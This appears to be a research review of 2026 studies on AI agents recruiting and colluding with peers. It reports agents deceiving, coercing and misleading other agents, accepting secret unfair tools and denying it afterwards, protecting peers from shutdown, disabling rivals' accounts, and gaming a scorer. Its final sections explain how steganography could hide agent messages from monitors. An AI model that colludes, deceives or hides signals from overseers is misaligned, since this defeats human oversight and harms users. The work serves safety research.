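In the other peer setting, two assistants had to arrange a one-hour meeting between the team leaders they worked for. Neither assistant could see the other leader's calendar. Each leader's preferred hour clashed with an appointment in the other's calendar, but both leaders were always free at one other hour. In baseline runs, the assistants nearly always agreed on that hour. The influencer scored 1 for getting its leader's preferred hour, 0.5 for another hour when its leader was free, and 0 for a clash or no meeting.

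| Influencer's instruction | Got its preferred hour | No meeting agreed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

With persuasion, the influencer got its preferred hour far more often than in the baseline, but its attempts ended without a meeting almost as often as they succeeded, so on average it gained nothing. This was partly because its instructions told it to hold out for the preferred hour. In every run that ended without a meeting, the influencer had refused to accept a different hour. A recruiter that was free to compromise might lose fewer targets.

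The results depended heavily on the target model. Under persuasion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up the hour the influencer wanted in only 1% of runs, compared with 62% for GPT-5.4 mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually offered the compromise hour and stuck to it. But when the influencer was free to lie, the model gave in 53% of the time. An agent that resists persuasion can therefore still be easy to deceive.

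Influencers with permission to deceive did at least as well in runs where the grader found no false statement as in runs where it found one. The lies it detected may therefore not explain these influencers' advantage, even though the target had no way to check what the influencer said about its own calendar. The grader counted only statements that the records contradicted, so it would have missed misleading omissions and many claims that nobody could check. These may explain much of the advantage. Permission to deceive may also have changed how the influencers negotiated in some other way.

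The coercion result is harder to interpret. Influencers could file a permanent critical review of the target's team leader, or report the target for misconduct, which might get it suspended. They made explicit threats in fewer than half of the runs, and they did at least as well in the runs without threats. Their instructions also forbade them to concede, so some targets may have given in because the influencer wouldn't, rather than to avoid punishment. Smith and colleagues mistakenly stopped these negotiations after 8 messages instead of 12, which probably increased the number that ended without a meeting.

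### How a recruiter would probably go about it

In the other three settings, the target was a reviewer who could approve or reject the influencer's proposal. Instructing the influencer to deceive raised approvals by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for coercion. These settings also produced the best evidence of what influencers said.

A grader found false claims in 57% of the transcripts from influencers that were supposed to persuade honestly, compared with 3.5% in the baseline. The transcripts with false claims accounted for 62% of the approvals that persuasion won. Human checkers agreed that about 85% of the flagged claims were false, so grading error alone doesn't explain the result. When Smith and colleagues removed the transcripts that contained false claims or broke other rules, persuasion still raised approvals by about 18 points. This suggests that honest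 persuasion can work, but only 37% of the persuasion transcripts remained after filtering, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

When the experimenters asked the influencers afterwards whether they had said anything they believed was false, about a third of those that had made false claims said they had. The rest may have been lying again, or may have made honest mistakes. So a recruiter with a strong reason to win the argument and little reason to check its facts may mislead its target without any plan to deceive, as seems to have happened in July 2026.

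Some influencers relied on claims that nobody in the conversation could check. In one setting, an influencer had to get a reviewer to approve code with a security flaw. It might say that the flaw didn't matter because of how the company's servers handled traffic, though it had no information about the servers. Reviewers often repeated such statements as fact. The grader didn't count these claims as false, because nothing in the available documents contradicted them.

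Threats seem to work poorly by comparison. When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and said it had no bearing on their assessment 77% of the time. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its coercion runs and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did, but reviewers approved Kimi's proposals no more often than Claude's.

Reviewers sometimes approved after a threat, but none gave the threat as a reason. Influencers nearly always argued their case as well, so the reviewers may have accepted the arguments. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments may instead have given reviewers a way to back down without admitting it. If so, the reviewers' stated reasons would understate the power of threats.

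To threaten a target, a recruiter also needs some power over it. Smith and colleagues gave their influencers more power over the target than an agent in that role would usually have. A typical peer can't damage another agent's record or get it suspended, but it can always offer arguments and make claims the target can't check. Recruiters are therefore more likely to combine persuasion with deception, and to make open threats only in exceptional cases.

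### Influence across a network

A recruiter in a larger system may reach many agents at once, and those agents also influence each other. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) covers 4,400 simulated discussions on small social networks. The networks had the same follower connections as five real Twitter groups of 18 to 42 members. In each discussion, one agent was told to persuade the others to agree with one of 55 policy statements, and in half of the discussions a rival argued for the opposite view. In each of ten rounds, the agents could post, comment, repost, like or do nothing. All the agents in a discussion ran on the same model, which was one of four, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

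After each round, the researchers asked every agent how far it agreed with the statement on a seven-point scale. They used the probability that the model gave to each option, not just its most likely answer. If pₖ is the probability of option k, the agent's stance is

b = Σ pₖ (k − 1) / 6

where 0 is complete disagreement and 1 is complete agreement. An agent split evenly between the fourth and fifth options would score about 0.58. This method can pick up a shift that is too small to change the agent's answer.

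With only one persuader, 69–83% of the agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.1 towards its position. In the densest network, where each agent follows a large share of the others, only 22–52% did. When there was a rival, the persuader that favoured the statement did better in the dense network than in the sparser ones. So having more connections doesn't always help a persuader. But there was only one dense network, and something else about it could explain the result.

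Opposition made a large difference. A lone persuader usually drew agents away from the view their model expressed when asked about the statement without discussion, but when two persuaders argued opposite sides, agents tended to finish close to that view. This suggests that a recruiter will do better if nobody argues against it, or if its request fits what the target's model already favours.

The experiment can't separate the effect of an agent's network position from that of its prior stance. The researchers gave agents closer to a persuader starting opinions more like the persuader's, so these agents both heard more from it and needed less convincing. The researchers also put the lone persuader in the most-followed position, which a real recruiter may not have.

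Agents not told to persuade could still pass influence on. In discussions with two persuaders, each message that an agent saw directly from one of them was associated with a small shift towards that persuader's side. Over the roughly 50 such messages that an agent saw from each persuader, the shifts would add up to between 0.16 and 0.32, depending on the model and the side. Messages relayed by other agents usually had a much weaker association. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which arguments against the statement had about as much effect when another agent relayed them as when the agent saw them directly.

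When there was only one persuader, most agents shifted their positions, but the number of its messages an agent saw did not reliably predict how far that agent shifted. It is therefore unclear how the persuader affected them. The agents' own posts would not have helped to explain it, because they announced a reversal in only 0.18% of their messages and showed some softening in about 12%.

### A hostile insider in a group

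Agents can also do harm by preventing others from agreeing. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three honest agents and a hostile insider started at random positions on a line from 0 to 20. The honest agents had ten rounds to gather at one position and sent each other short messages as they moved. They succeeded in 95% of games when a fourth honest agent replaced the insider. The success rate fell to 86% when the insider's prompt told it to prevent agreement, and to 83% when the insider had learned its strategy by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). With 500 games in each condition, the gap between the two insiders could easily be due to chance.

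Prompts made each honest agent stubborn, suggestible or neutral. The insider that relied on a prompt cut agreement from 96% to 72% among three suggestible agents, but only from 90% to 88% among three stubborn ones. Such comparisons are rough because each mix of agents played only 50 games. In one mix, the honest agents agreed more often when an insider was present.

Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify each honest agent's type. After observing one game, it was right every time, and an insider that used its predictions did about as well as one that was given the types in advance. A recruiter that can identify suggestible peers can choose its targets better. However, the researchers had written these types into the agents' prompts, which probably made them much easier to recognise than differences between agents in ordinary use.

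In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), a later study from the same group at Tulane University, Ju, Sun and colleagues trained a far more effective insider. They first trained a small model on records of earlier conversations to predict how the honest agents would reply. The insider then practised against this model and was rewarded when the simulated group failed. In a real debate, it drafted several messages, used the model to predict how the others would react to each, and sent the one it predicted would do the most damage.

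In the debates, three honest agents and the insider each answered a multiple-choice exam question, then discussed their answers over three rounds. The insider always backed the same wrong answer and tried to persuade the others to accept it. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%, whereas the strongest earlier attack that Ju and colleagues tested reduced it to 43%. In a version of the game on the line, the new insider cut the rate of agreement from 46% to 14%. The honest agents in this game used a small model that often failed to agree even without an attack, so these rates aren't comparable with those in the earlier study.

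Training accounted for most of the insider's success in the debates. Ju and colleagues used about 3,000 recorded debates to train the simulation that helped the insider choose messages, and about 3,000 live ones to refine the insider itself. Without the training or the simulation, the same model reduced accuracy only to 61%, so a model that only has a reason to mislead its peers may not be very good at it. An ordinary agent that became misaligned during a task would not have had this kind of practice against the particular agents it works with. An outside attacker could arrange such practice, but would need access to the system.

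The trained insider learned to offer plausible derivations of the wrong answer, to sound certain, and to claim that the group had already agreed. A language model acting as a monitor read each debate and tried to name the insider, but succeeded in only 13% of debates. It also accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider, so its accusations are weak evidence.

The insider's influence also depended on its position in the network. In the game on the line, it did the most damage when it could communicate with every honest agent, and less when it could reach only two. It had no effect when its only contact was at the end of a chain, or was a stubborn agent through which all the others communicated. An insider with one well-placed contact might do better, because the result also depended on whether the contact passed on the insider's influence. The attack also failed against honest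 agents that ran on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, so an insider can't always influence the agents it reaches.

Ju and colleagues largely protected the honest agents by training them on examples of the attack, teaching them to prefer the answers they had given when no insider was present. Their accuracy under attack rose to 69%, and they also resisted a different attack not seen in training. But the researchers didn't retrain the insider against these agents, so a persistent attacker might still succeed.

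*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) also reports that one persuasive adversary in a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding more agents or more rounds of debate didn't reliably help. A larger group won't necessarily correct one bad member, because the other members can also persuade each other of the mistake.

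### How far this supports the threat of recruitment

In these experiments, the experimenters gave the influencers a harmful aim and told them to influence other agents. The July recruiters had no such instruction, but the evidence still lacks a case of an agent that both decides to recruit and wins over a peer with no prior interest in its aim. The experiments don't test whether an agent with the ability and a motive would try to recruit, though it may be reasonable to expect that it would. Smith and colleagues also didn't control for whether the models realised they were being tested, which could have made them more or less restrained.

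The results may understate the danger in one respect, because the experimenters assigned the targets and the averages include many that were hard to influence. A recruiter could look for easier ones. In the meeting negotiations, an influencer limited to persuasion would have done very badly against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and quite well against GPT-5.4 mini. If agents running on both models had the access a recruiter needed, it would only have to find out which agent used which model.

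Most of the requests were mild, however, which probably makes agents look easier to recruit than they are. Developers train models to refuse clearly harmful requests, which gives an assistant little reason to refuse a different meeting time. An open invitation to steal data should meet more resistance, though how much depends on the target's willingness to collude. But a recruiter can disguise its request, as in the retailer's recovery drill, and for such requests the results on mild tasks may be a fairly good guide.

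Changing an agent's opinion is also different from changing its aim. An agent that accepts a wrong exam answer is still trying to answer correctly, and the targets in the research project were still trying to do good research. The changes in opinion may not have lasted, either. In the network experiment, for example, the agents stated their views while they could still see the recent posts, and they might have returned to their original views once the posts were gone.

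Recruitment doesn't always require a lasting change, because a target can serve the recruiter's aim without adopting it. One mistake by the backup agent is enough to send the database outside the company. But a recruiter that wants an ally for weeks, or an ally that will recruit others, needs the change to last through new tasks and new information. These experiments give little reason to think it would.

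## Why do agents agree to join, and when do they refuse?

Agents join most readily when they stand to gain and the request doesn't describe the arrangement as wrong. The best evidence comes from games in which most models accepted a secret advantage over the other players. Agents may also join because they were trained to do what other agents ask, because they copy their peers, or because they are attached to them. There is less evidence for these three explanations. In one experiment, agents with conflicting goals fought each other instead of cooperating.

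Each explanation for why agents join predicts different behavior. An agent that joins for its own gain should lose interest when the gain disappears, while one that defers to others should comply even if it gets nothing. An agent that imitates others does not need to be asked. An agent attached to a peer should accept a worse outcome for itself so that the peer benefits.

### Joining for a share of the gain

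In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents an unfair advantage in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, a player lays cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge faces a higher risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody clears the pollution from a shared river. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five steps.

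Each of the two tools on offer was for a pair of players. One was a private message channel, and the other gave strategic hints, such as never to challenge each other. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to everyone else, and an agent could refuse it without penalty. An agent that accepted invited a partner, who could also refuse, and the tool worked only if both agreed.

Ten of the 12 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, so telling agents that the tool was unfair did little to deter most of them. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged the unfairness but accepted anyway for the strategic benefit. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every standard offer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairness as its reason.

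The standard prompt told agents to maximise their survival and points, which explains some of this. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 100% to 24%. But GPT-4.1 still took the private channel every time, and the eight open-weight models behaved as before. The prompt still explained the scoring, so these models may still have treated winning as the goal.

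Agents that accepted a private channel also used it. Zeng and Rudzicz had four small models play the games, and in Liar's Bar the channel cut the partners' rate of challenges from 97.6% to 30.7%. Their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. Roughly three-quarters of their private messages contained a pact not to challenge each other. These models are old and weak by 2026 standards, so a stronger model might play differently.

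This is evidence of willingness to collude, but it is quite different from recruitment because the offer came from the game's designer, and an agent might reasonably have taken it as part of the game. When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped attributing the channel to the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell to 52% and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 100% to 0%, although the rates for most other models hardly changed.

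The invitation to a partner is closer to real recruitment because it comes from a peer. GPT-4.1 proposed 97% of its hint alliances to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-R1 proposed 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's proposed alliances and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's went ahead, which implies that the other partners almost always agreed. One model that refuses can block a lot of collusion, at least when the proposer gets only one try, but a real recruiter could ask another agent.

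### Agents that talk about colluding and don't do it

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, studied teams that are supposed to cooperate. Their agents divided up software tasks, scheduled hospital patients or arranged meetings. A language model read the agents' messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. To measure what the agents did, the researchers used regret, which is the shortfall from the best joint result. If F(x) is the team's score when its members make the choices x, and x* is the best set of choices, then

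regret = F(x*) − F(x)

Suppose agents A, B, C and D each pick a task. Each can earn at most 6 points, and from a different task, so the best joint score is 24. A and B collude and persuade C and D to take poor tasks. The four agents score 6, 5, 2 and 4 points, a total of 17, so the team's regret is 24 − 17 = 7.

Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. In the example, this is 0 for A, 1 for B, 4 for C and 2 for D. The average is 0.5 for the colluders, A and B, and 3 for C and D. The difference, 2.5, is the coalition advantage. It means that A and B came closer than their teammates to the most each could have earned.

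A clumsy but honest team also has regret, and two honest agents may have an advantage by luck, so the researchers compared each team with itself on the same problem under different conditions. In the main experiment, they gave two randomly selected agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude, and repeated this with 19 models.

The private channel raised the average collusion score for messages by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. Eleven of the 19 models had a higher advantage with the channel, about what chance would produce. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the channel mainly leads to collusive talk.

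Even that may overstate the result. In one of their examples, an agent privately claims a task that suits it, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates, as sensible colleagues would. An extra channel also gives two agents more room to coordinate, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of secrecy. GPT-4.1 mini's behaviour changed more clearly, with its coalition advantage rising by 2.18 over 50 runs. But the researchers selected this model for the longer test because it had already shown a large effect.

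Instructions mattered much more than opportunity. When the prompt told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the message score rose by at least a point in 15. Without the instruction, the message score rose that much in only two models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage in all three kinds of task even when its prompt told it to collude, though it's unclear whether it was unwilling to collude or just bad at it.

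Kimi K2's agents planned to collude on the software tasks but were ineffective, often passing over choices that would have helped them. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". Letting the colluders choose first made no significant difference, so the problem was not that their teammates had already taken the good options. To be useful, a recruit has to carry out the plan as well as agree to it, and it has to be in the right position. In the hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims fairly reliably, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little.

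An agent may also be only partly won over. Nakamura and colleagues describe its aim as a mixture,

(1 − λ) × team's score + λ × coalition's score

where λ runs from 0, for an agent that cares only about the team, to 1, for one that cares only about the coalition. Imagine that an honest choice is worth 10 to the team and 2 to the coalition, and a collusive one is worth 6 and 8. The agent will collude only if λ is above 0.4. An agent at 0.3 might sound sympathetic in conversation and still do its job. The agents don't calculate λ themselves, but it is a useful way to see how talk and action can come apart.

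### Persuasion tactics and network shapes

In another test, two colluding agents used one of three tactics to influence their teammates. In helpful misdirection, a colluder presented a poor choice as good for the teammate. In an authority nudge, it posed as the organiser, and in a reciprocity trade, it framed its proposal as a favour. Nakamura and colleagues tried each tactic with all nine combinations of three models and three network shapes. The table compares the colluders' average regret with that of colluders who used no tactic, so a lower figure means the tactic helped them.

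| Tactic | Combinations in which it lowered the colluders' regret | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful misdirection | 5 of 9 | 1.4 times the regret without a tactic |
| Authority nudge | 5 of 9 | 2.65 times |
| Reciprocity trade | 3 of 9 | 2.77 times |

Helpful misdirection was the safest tactic. With the two bolder ones, both colluders sometimes chose the same attractive task and lost points for the clash. Misdirection helped all three models in a star network, where every agent communicates through a central one. It helped only one model when all the agents could reach each other, and only one in a random network. With five runs per combination, these differences could be noise.

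The tactics sidelined teammates without recruiting them, so they show more about how colluders deceive outsiders than about whether outsiders would agree to join.

### Deference learned in training

Agents may accept requests because developers train them to work together. OpenAI trains its frontier models to use a collaboration tool that lets a model start a few subagents, give them tasks and exchange information with them. A subagent's job is to do what another agent asks. A model with this training could plausibly mistake a message on a shared board from an agent it doesn't know for an assignment.

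OpenAI's explanation concerns a slightly different behaviour, the use of unofficial channels. When its staff reviewed past training runs, they found rare cases in which agents without the collaboration tool had improvised a substitute. An agent would leave a note in shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test a system. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present, and start collaborating there. Training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with the official tool, where collaboration is beneficial.

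In one training run that contributed to the research model behind the July attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the rate of more serious kinds, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

This plausibly explains why the agents looked for one another and talked. The evidence that the same training also made them accept peers' requests is indirect. KAM1196A reasoned in July that it should "obey" the collective. Wijk and colleagues also report that agents on the board developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, which work only if agents defer to whoever posts them. But people with no habit of obedience also adopt such rules to avoid duplicating work.

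OpenAI's reviewers could see that the behaviour became more serious during training, but a review after the fact can't establish the cause. Wijk and colleagues did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. In July, the agents that complied also hoped to learn how to beat the scorer, so either deference or shared interest could explain why they complied. A better test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the collaboration tool and one without, and have a peer ask each for something outside its task that doesn't benefit it.

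### Imitation of peers

Imitation may have drawn some agents into the July attack. Nakamura and colleagues tested a simpler form of social influence with teams of GPT-4.1 mini agents arranging meetings. Hostile agents repeatedly broadcast the same false claim, such as that a certain participant was away all week. The more agents repeated the claim, the more the others believed it, and in most network shapes belief rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it.

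When each hostile agent instead lied about a different participant, the lies often failed to convince the other agents in networks where agents could easily check with one another. So agents seem more likely to believe a claim when several peers repeat it. A recruiter with a few allies could exploit this by having them all vouch for its story.

It is reasonable to believe that a colleague is away because four others say so. This experiment didn't test whether agents would join an attack because four others had joined. The shared lie did less damage to the team's schedule than the agents' belief in it would suggest, so agents can accept a false claim without changing much of what they do.

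### Attachment to peers

A 2026 study at the University of California, Berkeley, examined models that protect a peer from shutdown. If models do this out of attachment, a recruiter could exploit that attachment by claiming that its own operator is about to delete it. However, a model can protect a peer without agreeing to serve that peer's aim.

These experiments also have to rule out other motives. A model may object to a peer's shutdown because it is irreversible, and might object just as much to the deletion of a valuable file. It may also take the scenario as a hint that the experimenter wants resistance, or act out a familiar story about loyal machines. To separate attachment from these motives, researchers would have to compare how the model responds to the loss of a peer and of an equally valuable file, and to the loss of a familiar peer and of a stranger. They would also have to test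 whether the model still helps when it has to give something up to do so.

Some behaviour in the July records looks like attachment. One agent that found the message board wrote, "We've found other agents!", and some agents said that helping their peers was a reason they joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag that others had worked out, so that the newcomers would not become "poisoned" as well.

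Shared interest explains these cases about as well. An agent with an impossible task had good reason to welcome help, and an unpoisoned newcomer was more useful to the group than a poisoned one. The recruiters also urged agents to give up their own runs, which suggests they valued the project more than they valued particular peers.

### Agents that fought instead of joining

The strongest evidence that agents don't automatically side with each other comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments on groups of Claude agents. In one experiment, which Anthropic ran after seeing a similar situation in real use, three copies of the same model had contradictory tasks: each had to convert the same server software from Python to a different programming language. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in skybrian-links' *Patterns and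 problems in multiagent systems*, none of the agents knew at first that the others were there, and each episode lasted four hours.

The agents noticed changes that undid their work and assumed someone was obstructing them on purpose. *When AI Agents Clash*, a news report on the study, describes how they escalated the conflict and disabled each other's accounts. They were defending the tasks their principals had given them. If copies of a model were strongly attached to each other, or deferred to whichever agent had started first, at least some would probably have given way early.

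This fits the shared-interest explanation. Only one language could win, so any agent that helped a peer would have failed at its own task. In July, by contrast, one agent's method of getting past the scorer could have helped all of them. An agent strongly committed to its assigned task may therefore be harder to recruit when its peers are rivals and easier to recruit when they offer a way to succeed.

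Rival agents can also agree to stop fighting. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) is a commentary on the experiments. A truce that suits the agents but leaves their users worse off comes close to collusion. So conflicting goals may delay cooperation without preventing it, particularly if fighting keeps every agent from finishing. Anthropic tested only its own models and told none of them to recruit others, so the result can't show how they would have responded to skilled persuasion.

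### How the wording of a request changes the answer

In the secret-tools experiments, whether agents accepted or refused often depended on how the offer was worded, even though the tool itself stayed the same. Zeng and Rudzicz wrote a neutral version that still called the tool private and exclusive but left out the unfairness and the adversarial language. They tested it on the two models that had refused the standard offer, and later on four newer models.

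| Model | Channel, unfair offer | Channel, neutral offer | Hints, unfair offer | Hints, neutral offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Every model in the table accepted at least one of the tools more often when the offer was neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused when the researchers removed the label "unfair" but kept the rest of the standard offer, so that word was not the only reason for refusal. When the offer carried a stronger warning that raised explicit ethical concerns, acceptance fell to between 0% and 16% among the larger models, though three of the small models still accepted at least 55% of the time.

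A recruiter writes its own request and has no reason to warn that the offer is unfair. If an agent refuses openly unfair offers, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would refuse a real recruiter. Zeng and Rudzicz make much the same point about attackers who offer tools.

Acceptance of the neutral offer is harder to interpret. The agents may have been willing to cheat as long as nobody called it cheating, or they may not have realised that the tool would harm anyone. Under the same neutral wording, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything. The prospect of an advantage over the other players seems to have attracted them.

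Agents are also harder to deceive into joining when they can check the facts. When Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a reliable record of a participant's availability, the number that accepted a false claim about it fell from 8 in 40 to none. A similar record would help the backup agent in the retailer example, which could look up whether a recovery drill was really due, but it would not deter an agent that understands the plan and expects to benefit.

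Being watched has a less predictable effect. Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted the neutral channel when the prompt did not mention an evaluator. It never accepted when the prompt mentioned one, even if the prompt said that the evaluator could not see the decision. The mention may have reminded the model that this was a test. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted every neutral offer whether or not an evaluator could see them.

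When Zeng and Rudzicz asked agents that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so, some denied it. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time the questioner could see only its public answer. Under the same condition, it also usually denied accepting fair tools, so it may not have been hiding misconduct in particular. The two OpenAI models sometimes denied accepting secret tools but never fair ones. Claude Opus 5 always told the truth. In 65 of the 72 denials, the agent had kept the tool.

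## Can agents signal to each other without being noticed?

AI agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and in one 2026 experiment they learned to do so even though the sender was told to keep the information secret. But a hidden message works only if the receiver can read it, so a recruiter approaching a peer for the first time nearly always has to use plain language. Hidden signals are much more useful to agents that already work together.

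Zeng and Rudzicz gave their agents a private channel. A deployed agent would usually have to hide its signals in messages that a monitor (a person, program or model that checks agents' messages for misconduct) can also read.

### Open messages, private jargon and steganography

Agents can signal to each other unnoticed, without hiding anything in their messages, if they have a place to write that nobody watches, such as the message board of July 2026. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the original board without detecting it, and that the agents eventually set it up again. Anyone who found such a board could read it, so a monitor's main task is to find out where agents can leave text.

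Private jargon can be hard for outsiders to follow. The July agents called one another "poisoned", which meant little to anyone who didn't know their theory about the scorer. Jargon can develop even when agents aren't trying to hide anything. Anderson points out that training agents to cooperate within limits on text and turns rewards terse messages that people may find harder to read. An outsider can see that the wording is odd, but not always why. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model that is worded so strangely that it could be either a harmless quirk or an attempt at a code.

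Steganography hides the fact that there is a message. A monitor sees what looks like a normal status report and has no reason to look further. An encrypted message, by contrast, is unreadable but visible, and a line of gibberish in a sales report would attract attention.

For recruitment, the important difference is how much a stranger can understand. A stranger can read an open message and may work out some jargon from context, but it sees only the status report in a steganographic message.

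### How much evidence a hidden message leaves

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave a definition of security that later work still uses. It treats the monitor's job as a choice between two hypotheses: that a text is innocent, or that it carries a hidden message. Let P(x) be the probability that an agent writes the text x when it has nothing to hide, and Q(x) the probability that it writes x when it is hiding something. The relative entropy between the two is

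D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible texts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If D is zero, the two kinds of text have exactly the same probabilities, and no test can tell them apart, however much computing power the monitor has. A larger D gives the monitor more to work with.

Suppose an agent ends half of its ordinary updates with a thank-you, but 57% of those that carry a hidden message, and nothing else about the updates changes. Then

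D = 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.57) + 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.43) ≈ 0.01 nats

A result called Pinsker's inequality turns this number into a limit on any detector. The detector's advantage is the share of message-carrying texts that it flags, minus the share of innocent texts that it flags by mistake. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the messages are independent, their relative entropies add up, so for n messages

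advantage ≤ √(nD / 2)

The limit is √0.005, or about 0.07, for one message with D = 0.01, and √0.5, or about 0.71, for a hundred such messages. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate could therefore catch at most 12% of hidden messages by judging each one separately. If it judged an agent's last hundred messages together, it might catch up to 76% of the agents that were hiding messages.

These are upper limits, and a real detector may do worse. With one update, the best detector in the thank-you example flags every thank-you, which gives an advantage of 0.07, equal to the limit. With a hundred updates, the best detector counts the thank-yous and flags any agent with 54 or more. This would catch about 76% of the agents hiding messages but also flag about 24% of the innocent ones, an advantage of only 0.52. With a thousand updates, the advantage would be about 0.97.

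A monitor that keeps long histories has a much better chance of detecting hidden signals than one that reads each message separately, because to stay equally safe over a hundred times as many messages, the sender has to make each one a hundred times less informative to the detector. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, describes this tradeoff, in which the sender can become less detectable only by conveying less hidden information. Ghanem also warns that agents could spread a message over many sessions, so that a monitor looking at one session at a time would see very little of it.

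Detection would be harder in practice than this arithmetic suggests. An agent's updates on the same job tend to resemble each other, so a hundred of them may contain much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. A more serious problem is that the monitor has to know P, and it's not obvious how it could. Anwar and colleagues point out that the usual approach is circular for language models' reasoning, because collecting samples of innocent text requires someone to decide first which texts are innocent, which is the problem the monitor was supposed to solve. Normal reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so saying thank you 57% of the time might be normal for a particular agent. Anwar and colleagues propose comparing what different readers can do with the same text, which requires no sample of innocent text.

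A hidden message may also leave no evidence. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a sender that controls the random choices can encode a message in them without changing the word probabilities. D is then zero, so a longer history doesn't help detect the message. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) discusses this method, which needs a secret key that both sides already have. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 could not do even ordinary secret-key encryption unaided, but it could with a tool for running code. An agent with a code shell may therefore find it harder to get the key to its partner than to do the computation.

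### The difficulty of first contact

Before two agents can exchange hidden messages, they have to agree on what the messages can be, how to hide them in text and how to extract them. Motwani and colleagues add that the agents have to reach this agreement without discussing it, because the monitor would read the discussion too.

A recruiter and an agent it doesn't know have not agreed on how to hide and find messages. In the retailer example, the report agent might hide "export the customer table" in a comment about weekly sales, but the backup agent would see only a comment about weekly sales. If the report agent first explained how to find the hidden text, that explanation would be an open message and would reveal the scheme.

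Even with an agreed code, hidden messages may carry too little information for an argument. A hundred words of English contain about 500 letters, or 500 bits at the common rough estimate of one bit per letter. An agent that hid two bits in each message would need 250 messages to send a paragraph of that length. Answering objections would take more, and the backup agent raised two before it gave in. Hidden messages are better suited to short signals such as "now" or "the second one".

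A recruiter would therefore do better to approach the target openly with an innocent-sounding reason, as the report agent did with its recovery drill. A good lie hides the purpose from both the target and the monitor, and needs no secret code. Steganography becomes useful afterwards, when the two agents have to coordinate without being noticed.

Public-key steganography is one way for agents to exchange hidden messages without first sharing a secret. Backes and Cachin, in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, study schemes in which the receiver publishes a key and keeps a matching one private. Anyone can use the public key to write a hidden message that only the receiver can read. But the agent being recruited must already have made the keys and must check incoming text for hidden messages, and an agent that has never considered colluding has no reason to do either.

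### Whether copies of one model are strangers

The argument about first contact looks weakest when the two agents are copies of one model, as most of the July attackers were. Because copies have had the same training, they might independently choose the same code. Similarly, two people who have to meet in a strange city but can't contact each other might both go to the main station. Economists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point.

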